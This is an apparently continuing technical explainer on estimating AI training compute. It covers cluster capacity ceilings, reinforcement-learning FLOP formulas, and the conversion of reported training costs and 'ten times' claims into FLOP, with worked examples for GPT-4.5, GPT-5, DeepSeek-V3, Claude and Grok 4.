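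One possible explanation is that the second building opened earlier than Epoch AI inferred by interpolating between satellite images. A total of 58,000 chips would be well within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. The other is that only some of the chips were at Goodyear, which OpenAI's account supports. In a company video about the training of GPT-4.5, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for the run, so the team had to use several. If so, even an accurate count of the chips at Goodyear would be too low for the run.

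OpenAI's total capacity provides a rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If that number grew at a steady rate, OpenAI had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, and training GPT-4.5 would have used between a fifth and a half of them. Any share in that range is possible, although using half the chips for one five-month run would have left far fewer for customers and experiments.

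In the video, OpenAI's staff also described several very large test runs before the real one, which would have kept the chips busy before training began. The final run was slow at first and sped up considerably after engineers fixed some problems. At one stage, the projected finish was about two years away. Multiplying the full duration by the speed reached late in the run would therefore overestimate the total compute.

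### Why capacity is only a ceiling

A training run can use only a small fraction of a site's capacity, as happened when Microsoft later trained its own model in Arizona. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes pretraining on 8,192 GB200s at a single site near Phoenix, which Epoch AI identifies as Goodyear. Those chips equal about 21,000 H100s, or about a tenth of the 205,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the site has held since September 2025.

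The run was also short. Microsoft AI reports that useful training took up 90% of the elapsed time and that 51 hours were lost, which implies the run lasted 510 hours, or three weeks. Utilization was about 20%. Together these figures give 6.8e24 FLOP, close to the 6.3e24 that the 6ND rule gives for 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens.

Suppose an outsider knew only that the model was trained at Goodyear, and assumed that training used the whole site for 90 days at 40% utilization. The estimate would be 6.3e26 FLOP, a hundred times too high. Of that error, the share of the site accounts for a factor of ten, the duration for about four, and utilization for two.

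Large sites can hold many runs at once. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4 in the time GPT-4's training took. But a site's capacity limits a run's compute only if the whole run took place there, and GPT-4.5 was not trained at a single site. A safer upper bound is the total capacity available to the developer across all sites.

Epoch AI published estimates of that capacity for five developers in September 2026. The last column below shows how much compute a 90-day run could perform if it used every chip, at 40% of the 16-bit peak:

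| Developer, December 2025 | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Ceiling for a 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5.4e27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4.9e27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3.7e27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.1e27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.9e27 |

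These ceilings are 4 to 11 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. An 8-bit run could perform perhaps 1.5 times as much computation, which would raise the ceilings further.

The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the 1.9 GW refers to IT power. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, so the conversion is probably sound. For Anthropic, the main source is an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a stake in the comparison, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller figure.

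For Google and Meta, the difficulty is estimating how much of the parent company's computing capacity its AI lab uses. According to the estimate in Epoch AI's article, Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. About half of its computing capacity for machine learning went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran recommendation systems. Counting all of Google's capacity as DeepMind's would make an already loose upper bound 2.5 times higher.

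Developers use most of their chips for work other than training their next model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between serving users and research and development, and final training runs take only a minority of the research and development share. Nobody has published a split for the months when a given model was trained, so there is no reliable fraction for turning the ceiling set by a developer's total compute into an estimate.

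The ceiling should also reflect the developer's capacity at the time of the run. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, so it had about twice as much in December as in the middle of the year.

Even so, a loose ceiling can rule out a rumor. Training a model with 1e28 FLOP would have taken about 170 days on all the chips OpenAI had in December 2025, at 40% utilization. A claim that OpenAI completed such a run during 2025 would be false, because it had far fewer chips for most of the year and used half of its compute to serve users.

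## Adding the compute used after pretraining

Most of the estimates so far cover only pretraining, which is no longer enough for reasoning models. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, an estimate that omits it is too low by a factor of two.

### Counting the operations

Reinforcement learning adds the cost of writing answers to the cost of learning from them. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations. Learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, or 6N, as in pretraining. If the model generates G tokens and the developer trains on a fraction f of them:

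Reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 2NG + 6NfG

Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens and the developer trains on half of them:

2 × 4e10 × 5e12 + 6 × 4e10 × 0.5 × 5e12 = 4e23 + 6e23 = 1e24 FLOP

That is about 30% of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar active size.

The fraction f is often below one because the model can't learn anything from some answers. Many developers have the model attempt each problem several times and compare each score with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, and the software can drop the group. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts per problem and filtered out such groups. The value of f doesn't need to be exact, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the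 total by only 1.6.

G matters more, and developers seldom publish it. It equals the number of training steps times the number of answers per step times the average answer length in tokens. If the model is trained as an agent, G should also include the tokens it reads from files and tool output, since these pass through the model too.

Some methods add another forward pass to compare the model with a frozen earlier copy. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives the formula (8 + 2γ) × parameters × tokens. The 8 is 2 for generating each token plus 6 for training on it, assuming every token is kept. When γ is 1, the 2γ term adds one more forward pass, and a token of reinforcement learning takes 5/3 times as much compute as a pretraining token.

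### Why chip time overstates it

Developers who disclose anything about reinforcement learning usually give chip-hours. A chip-hour of reinforcement learning converts to fewer FLOP than one of pretraining because the model has to generate text, and reading parameters from memory limits how fast it can do so, as it does when a model serves users. In pretraining the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they read the parameters.

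Long answers also make the shorter ones wait. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two open models for Cantonese. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the clock time. Generation accounted for 87% of a typical training step.

In their study of research spending, Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, an hour of reinforcement learning involves 44% as many operations as an hour of pretraining if utilization is 5–20%, and 14% as many if it is 1–10%.

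A large run by Khatri and colleagues suggests that the lower range is realistic, at least for research code. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 chip-hours on GB200s. With their standard batch of 768 answers, each at most 14,336 tokens long, the model wrote at most 8.1e10 tokens. Even if they trained on every token, the run used 5.2e21 FLOP, while the chips could have performed 9.0e23 at peak speed. Utilization was therefore about 0.6%. Even if the run used the largest batch and longest answers tested in the study, utilization would be only a few percent. A leading developer training a large model probably does better than this.

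Khatri and colleagues state that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. This widely cited figure is 100,000 H800-hours divided by the 2.664 million H800-hours of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, so it compares chip time rather than operations. At 10% utilization, the 100,000 hours give 3.6e22 FLOP, or about 1% of the pretraining operations.

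Estimates based on a known training cluster can also miss compute, because the answers used in reinforcement learning can be generated elsewhere. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from Cursor, a maker of programming tools. During reinforcement learning, the cloud company Fireworks generated the answers on clusters in the United States and Europe that needed no direct connection to the training cluster. Cursor also used a 4-bit format for most of the forward pass and an 8-bit format for the backward pass, so an estimate can't use a single peak chip speed for the whole run.

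### What developers have disclosed

Cursor has also given some of the few public figures for the share of compute used in later training. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the compute had gone into that base model, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute for Composer 2's successor, which has the same base, according to Cursor's *Composer* page.

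| Model | Later training | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | All post-training, 5,000 chip-hours | Pretraining, 2.664 million | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Reinforcement learning, 100,000 | Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, 2.664 million | 3.75% |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) | Reinforcement learning, 763 | The developer's other training, about 52,500 | 1.5% |
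| *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) | Main reinforcement-learning stage, 1,697 | The developer's other training, 327 | 519% |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | Base model | About 300% |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | Base model | About 570% |

These ratios aren't comparable because the Cantonese and Indian developers started from existing models, and their figures leave out the pretraining of those models. At 519%, reinforcement learning used most of the compute in a small project, but that is no reason to think it used more than the original pretraining. The Cantonese developers also used 775 chip-hours on failed attempts, which don't count toward the compute of the final run.

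Composer 2.5 looks like the best evidence that later training can exceed pretraining. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads Cursor's chart as attributing 7.5% of the model's compute each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. According to Digital Applied (2026), Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and processed 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies 3.0e24 FLOP. If that is 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took 4.0e25 FLOP, and Cursor used 3.4e25 of that.

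Cursor probably didn't perform that many operations. If all of its part of the compute had gone to reinforcement learning, the model would have processed about 130 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as in Kimi K2's pretraining. Cursor may have been comparing chip time or spending rather than operations. If its chips ran at a quarter of Moonshot's utilization, its part would be 8.4e24 FLOP and the total would be 1.4e25 FLOP.

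The leading developers have disclosed less. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's first two major reasoning models, o1 and o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the model used the same amount of pretraining compute as Grok 3 and about as much again for reinforcement learning, but it did not make clear whether "compute" meant operations or chip time. Assuming nearly all of Grok 3's estimated 4.6e26 FLOP was pretraining, Grok 4's total would be 9.2e26 FLOP if the operations were equal, or 5.2e26 to 6.6e26 FLOP if the chip time was equal, based on the utilization figures above. Epoch AI's estimate of about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 is closer to the chip-time range.

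The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute in one model is a poor guide to the ratio in another. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested how best to divide a fixed budget between the two stages. For a model of a given size, the best split put most of a small budget into pretraining, but pretraining's share fell as the budget grew. For larger models, extra reinforcement learning did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and more pretraining could be the better use of compute.

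Newer disclosures don't show how much compute was used after pretraining. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published curves of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes to Kaplan the more useful statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. If that figure covers only pretraining, some of these models could exceed 1e26 FLOP in total.

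### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without publishing its training compute. Epoch AI gives a median estimate of about 5e25 FLOP and considers a total below 1e26 likely. It assumes that reinforcement learning used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining.

The geometric midpoint of that range is 45%. A total of 5e25 then implies about 3.4e25 for pretraining, and varying only the reinforcement-learning share gives:

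3.4e25 × 1.1 = 3.8e25 FLOP

3.4e25 × 3 = 1.0e26 FLOP

A 20-fold uncertainty about reinforcement-learning compute therefore changes the total by less than a factor of three. Uncertainty about pretraining compute also affects the whole total, because the reinforcement-learning figure is a percentage of pretraining compute.

Epoch AI also argues that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. By a rough estimate, reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI chose a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could in the time available.

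Outsiders can observe GPT-5's release date, its competition and its better results on many tasks, but not its active parameters, token count or amount of reinforcement learning. The tenfold saving is an inference from limited data, and Epoch AI notes that it varies by benchmark. Outsiders also can't estimate GPT-5's compute from its benchmark scores, because the usual method for doing so fails for reasoning models.

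OpenAI had an estimated 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which at 40% utilization could perform 1e26 FLOP in eight days. The argument therefore depends on how OpenAI chose to use its chips, not on a shortage of them.

The conclusion would be wrong if GPT-5's training used much more reinforcement learning than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024 to 100% eight months later and about 560% by GPT-5's release. But developers may not have scaled up that fast, and low hardware utilization makes the result hard to believe. Bringing GPT-5 to 2e26 FLOP would take about 1.7e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which at 10% utilization would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than six months.

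The claim that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 would also fail if GPT-5's pretrained model were larger than assumed, and nothing OpenAI has published rules that out. The claim would fail most easily if GPT-4.5 took less compute than its hardware suggests. Epoch AI's list of large models gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4e25 FLOP, a low-precision figure that is too close to the 5e25 estimated for GPT-5 to show which model took more. The estimate that GPT-5 took less than 1e26 FLOP is therefore better supported than the claim that it took less than GPT-4.5.

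### When a release continues from an earlier model

Developers often release several models that share one pretraining run. An estimate of a single model's training compute should include every stage that changed its parameters, even stages run by another company. Composer 2.5's total therefore includes the pretraining of Kimi K2, the further training that produced Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's own training.

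Adding up the totals of several releases counts any stages they share more than once. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1 and R1-Zero as built on DeepSeek-V3's pretrained base. Each of the three models has a total of at least 3.3e24 FLOP because each total includes that pretraining, which DeepSeek performed only once. Denain and Wu counted each base model once for this reason when they estimated what companies spent on final runs.

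Including a teacher model's compute can also lead to double counting. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from the R1 series into V3 during post-training. R1's total includes V3's pretraining, so adding it to V3's total would count that pretraining twice.

In its database, Epoch AI treats later training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or clearly used a pretrained model in a separate phase. Under that rule, most of Composer 2.5's compute could be recorded in a separate fine-tuning column. Anyone using the database's figure for a reasoning model should check both columns.

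For closed models, outsiders may not know that two releases share a pretrained base model. An OpenAI developer said on a podcast in 2025 that the standard version of GPT-4.1 used an older pretrained model, probably the one behind GPT-4o, from about a year earlier. An estimate based on the chips OpenAI used in the months before GPT-4.1's release would miss that pretraining.

Some models no longer have a final training run with a clear end. Cursor trains Composer on its interactions with users and releases improved versions several times a day. Composer would have generated the text for users anyway, so it makes sense to count only the 6N operations for each token used in training and treat the 2N for generation as part of serving the product. The total still rises with every update, so an estimate needs to include the date it applies to.

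## Converting reported costs into compute

Sometimes a rough cost is all that a developer reveals about a training run. Companies can rent AI chips by the hour, so a sum of money converts into chip time, and chip time converts into FLOP by the hardware formula:

Chip-hours = dollars ÷ price per chip-hour

Training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Suppose a run cost $30 million, on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization.

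$30,000,000 ÷ $2 = 15 million H100-hours

1.5e7 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 = 2.1e25 FLOP

At these rates a dollar buys about 7e17 FLOP, so 1e25 FLOP costs $14 million and 1e26 costs $140 million. Other plausible prices and utilizations give different answers for the same $30 million:

| Price per H100-hour | 30% utilization | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 2.1e25 | 2.8e25 | 3.6e25 |
| $2.00 | 1.6e25 | 2.1e25 | 2.7e25 |
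| $3.00 | 1.1e25 | 1.4e25 | 1.8e25 |

The highest result is 3.3 times the lowest. That spread is tolerable by this field's standards, but the calculation assumes that the $30 million covered only chip rental for the final run. Reported costs often cover something different, and the resulting error can be much larger.

### What the money paid for

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of leading models in three ways. The simplest multiplies chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price. Epoch AI points out that this price already includes electricity and the network between servers, so adding them separately would count them twice.

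The second method, for developers that own their chips, counts the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply a chip's price by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which brings the A100 to about $30,600. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. By their formula, an hour of training uses up about $1.13 of a new A100's value, and $0.59 two years later.

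Rental costs were on average about twice as high as these amortized costs, partly because cloud companies need to make a profit. So if a developer reports $30 million in depreciation and electricity, and an outsider divides that by a rental price, the compute estimate will be about half the true figure.

The third method covers the model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence includes Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and BLOOM, an open model whose developers used about 63% of their compute on smaller versions. Pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the development cost of the four models studied.

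Electricity averaged 9% of the amortized cost, against 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network. Whether a reported cost includes electricity therefore has little effect on the compute estimate, much less than whether it includes salaries.

| What the reported figure covers | What to do before dividing by a rental price | Error if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips for the final run | Nothing | None |
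| Depreciation and electricity for owned chips | Double it | About 2x too low |
| All compute used to develop the model | Divide by 1.2–4 | 1.2–4x too high |
| Compute and staff for the whole development | Subtract staff, then divide by 1.2–4 | Higher still |
| Buying the cluster | Don't convert it; estimate the number of chips | Roughly 5–50x too high |

These definitions give very different costs for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost of $40 million for the final run, $90 million for the hardware used throughout development, and $800 million to buy the cluster. If $40 million corresponds to Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP, converting the other two costs at the same rate gives 4.7e25 and 4.2e26 FLOP.

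None of these three figures is new evidence about GPT-4's compute, though. OpenAI didn't publish them. Cottier and colleagues calculated them from estimates of the hardware and its use, so converting the $40 million back into FLOP only reverses their calculation. The same is true of most training costs in the press and in research reports. Before converting a cost, it helps to check whether it came from someone who knew what the developer actually spent.

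### Which price to use

*NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026*, from the cloud company Spheron, reports that renting one H100 cost between about $2.20 and $12.29 an hour in July 2026. Using that full range would make the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of 5.6, but a developer renting thousands of chips for months doesn't pay the highest list price. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that actual prices can be far below the public ones. They chose the list price for a three-year commitment as the best guide, even for developers that commit for less time.

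The price should also date from when the developer obtained the chips. For OpenAI's runs in 2024, Epoch AI used $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, a range around a general industry rate of $2.

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't sell them, so they are harder to price. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) warns that companies' internal costs can differ greatly from what customers pay. For the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimate a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for a comparable Nvidia chip. The manufacturing cost leaves out Google's research, while the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's markup. The same reported training cost could therefore correspond to very different amounts of compute, depending on Google's accounting.

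The chip type also affects the result. The cloud price that Cottier and colleagues used for BLOOM comes to $1.71 per A100-hour. At that price and 40% utilization, $30 million buys 7.9e24 FLOP, just over a third of what it buys on H100s at $2 per hour. An estimator who knows the cost but not the chip should therefore start by finding out when the run took place and which chips the developer could rent at the time.

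The conversion can be tested on two open models whose developers disclosed both cost and chip time. OPT-175B trained for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. At Cottier and colleagues' cloud prices, the same run would have cost $1.5 million, so converting the true cost at those prices would overestimate the compute by a factor of 1.3. Using their amortized cost instead would overestimate it by a factor of 2.8.

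BLOOM's cost is harder to convert. The project cost about $3 million, and the final run took 1.16 million A100-hours. Dividing $3 million by the cloud price of $1.71 per chip-hour gives 1.75 million hours, which is too high by a factor of 1.5 because the money also paid for experiments. Cottier and colleagues attribute $1.2 million to the final run because it used 37% of the project's energy. Dividing that amount by $1.71 gives 0.70 million hours, which is too low by a factor of 1.7 because the project apparently paid only about $1 per chip-hour. The first estimate was closer only because including the experiments partly offset the error from assuming too high a price.

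### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train" and declined to be more exact. He distinguishes the cost of training one model from a company's total spending, so the figure probably excludes general research, though it could still include some experiments or failed runs.

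If "a few" means two to five, the cost was $20 million to $50 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that gives 1.4e25 to 3.6e25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.6e25 FLOP, at the top of this range. Epoch AI's figure comes from benchmark scores rather than the cost, so the two estimates are largely independent and support each other. Elsewhere in the list, Epoch AI describes 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP as likely.

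The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is similar but secondhand. One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs* classed it as a model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Anthropic then told the newsletter's author that it wasn't, and that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's central estimate, based on comments like these, is 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26.

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the central estimate corresponds to $48 million, the low end to $15 million and the high end to $140 million. The high end looks too high for rented chips. To get 1.0e26 FLOP for $50 million, Anthropic would have needed H100s at about 90 cents an hour and 50% utilization. The high end also conflicts with Anthropic's statement, unless the true figure was just under 1.0e26 FLOP.

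A few inputs account for most of the width of such a range. A cost of $20 million to $50 million gives an error of 1.6x either way, a price of $1.50 to $3 gives 1.4x, and a utilization of 30% to 50% gives 1.3x. If these errors are independent, they combine to 1.9x. Allowing another factor of two for uncertainty about what the cost covers raises this to 2.5x, close to Epoch AI's range of about 3x either way. The calculation also assumes H100s, but Anthropic did not name the chip in either case.

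If Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet by continuing to train an earlier model, the reported cost might cover only the new training, which would make the compute estimate too low.

### Mistral Large

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, by dividing its reported cost by the price that Scaleway, a French cloud company, charges for compute. The estimate was 1.1e25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 1e25.

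At 40% utilization, 1.1e25 FLOP takes 7.7 million H100-hours. Scaleway now advertises H100s from €2.88 an hour, and at that price the bill would be about €22 million. If Mistral had negotiated a price 20% lower than the one Epoch AI used, the same money would have bought 1.4e25 FLOP. At a price 20% higher than Epoch AI's, it would have bought 9.2e24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision, and nobody could say with confidence from this evidence whether the model is above the threshold.

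### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost of recent years is the $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. It is also one of the easiest to interpret, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains where it came from. DeepSeek multiplied its chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 per H800-hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
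| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is its reported 2.8 million chip-hours multiplied by $2 an hour, so dividing it by any other price gives the wrong number of hours. The company didn't pay this amount to anyone. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* noted that DeepSeek hadn't rented the servers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours for the model, close to the reported number, but a cost of only $2.9 million, which implies a price of about $1.16 an hour. Dividing $5.576 million by that price would give 4.8 million hours, 1.7 times the reported number.

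DeepSeek also stated that the total left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Many readers overlooked this and were misled by comparing the figure with the billions that American companies spend in total. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because of the missing research costs. That seems unfair to DeepSeek, whose paper listed the exclusions right after giving the figure.

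Amodei made the same point about the comparison while accepting the $6 million figure. A fair comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, making DeepSeek-V3 roughly four to nine times cheaper. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given performance falls by about a factor of four a year, and he considered DeepSeek-V3 worse than the American models, so a gap of that size didn't look surprising. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion in total. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but the distinction between the cost of a training run and a company's total spending holds whether or not readers trust him.

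The public reaction came a month after V3, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, but the $5.6 million doesn't cover R1's own training. The 100,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero would add $200,000 at the same hourly price.

A reported cost can also cover only one stage of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $0.53 million for the Chinese model MiniMax-M1, but that covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, that is 3.8e23 FLOP. Before that stage, MiniMax continued pretraining the model, which has 46 billion active parameters, on 7.5 trillion tokens. That took 2.1e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Treating $0.53 million as the full cost would therefore make the estimate more than five times too low, even without counting the pretraining of the model MiniMax started from.

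### Why company budgets mislead

News reports and financial filings give a company's total spending on computing more often than the cost of one model. Such totals are much larger than the cost of final runs, even when they exclude the chips that serve customers. Denain and Wu compared the two for three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Final runs | Share |
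|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI total comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and that later reached journalists. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If the company spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would account for 8% of it. The documents' figures also include projections for the last quarter of the year.

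Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", so it is risky to treat the $3 billion labeled "training" as the cost of final runs. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $3 billion would buy 2.1e27 FLOP, about four times the largest publicly known run. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size and training duration gives about 185 million H100-hours, or 2.6e26 FLOP. Most of the $3 billion evidently went to something other than final runs.

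To estimate the final-run cost, Epoch AI added up the costs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025, assuming that spending comes some months before release. It calculated GPT-4.5's cost from the number of chips, the days of training and an hourly rate. For the others, such as GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, it estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars. The middle values for GPT-4.5 give about $390 million, roughly four-fifths of the total, so the 9.6% depends heavily on one model. Combining the uncertainties in its chip count, duration and price gives a range of $200 million to $750 million, so GPT-4.5 alone could account for 4% to 15% of the $5 billion.

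MiniMax and Z.ai reported their spending on research and development compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Those totals are firmer than OpenAI's. For the final runs, Denain and Wu took the estimated FLOP of each model released in a period one quarter later and ran the cost conversion in reverse:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

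The analysis assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour and varied price and utilization across 50,000 simulations. Each simulation used the same values for every model, because market prices tend to affect all of a company's runs together. Errors in price therefore don't average out across models.

MiniMax's higher share may come from one product, its video model Hailuo 02, whose cost is very uncertain (median $18 million, range $5 million to $51 million). Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's true share is probably below 12.3%, because its reported spending covers computing services bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns.

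These shares are smaller than the multiplier from Cottier and colleagues suggests. If development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, the final run accounts for 25–83% of the total. But that multiplier covers work toward one model, while a company's budget also pays for unsuccessful research, synthetic data and models it never releases. The multiplier is therefore more suitable when the reported figure is the cost of developing a particular model, and the company shares when it is an annual budget.

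Even then, a share of 10–23% gives the combined cost of every final run in the period. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on research and development compute, its final runs would cost $100 million to $230 million, or 7e25 to 1.6e26 FLOP at $2 an hour and 40% utilization. The largest run could be most of that or a small part of it, depending on how many models the developer released. Three companies are also too few to show what is normal, particularly for a developer that spends far more than OpenAI did in 2024.

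The full budget is more useful as an upper limit. MiniMax's $141 million would have bought about 1.0e26 FLOP at those rates, or 1.7e26 at $1.50 an hour and 50% utilization. MiniMax rents all its research computing, so it had no cluster of its own to add to this total, and a rumor that it had trained a 5e26-FLOP model on that budget would be false.

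## Interpreting claims such as "ten times the previous model"

Developers that won't publish a compute figure are often happy to publish a ratio. If outsiders have an estimate for the older model, known as the anchor, the conversion is a single multiplication:

Training compute = stated ratio × compute of the anchor

It is hard to find out what the ratio refers to. An estimator should ask what grew tenfold, relative to which model, in which stage of training, and how much the speaker rounded.

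### Ten times what

"Ten times the compute" can refer to several quantities, and most of them don't grow in step with FLOP.

| What grew tenfold | Increase in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Operations | 10x |
| Number of chips, same type | 10x only if the two runs lasted equally long at equal utilization |
| Chip-hours, after a move from A100s to H100s | About 32x at equal utilization |
| Spending, after the same move | About 27x at $1.71 per A100-hour and $2 per H100-hour |
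| Effective compute | Less than 10x if methods improved |

Several tenfold claims accompanied the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run with "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* puts it at ten times the reinforcement learning of Grok-3. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba credited the company's cluster with enabling ten times more reinforcement-learning compute than any rival model. Ba's baseline is rivals' compute, which xAI could only guess at. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, described tenfold steps from Grok-2 to Grok-3 and from Grok-3 to Grok 4, for a total of "100 times more training than Grok 2".

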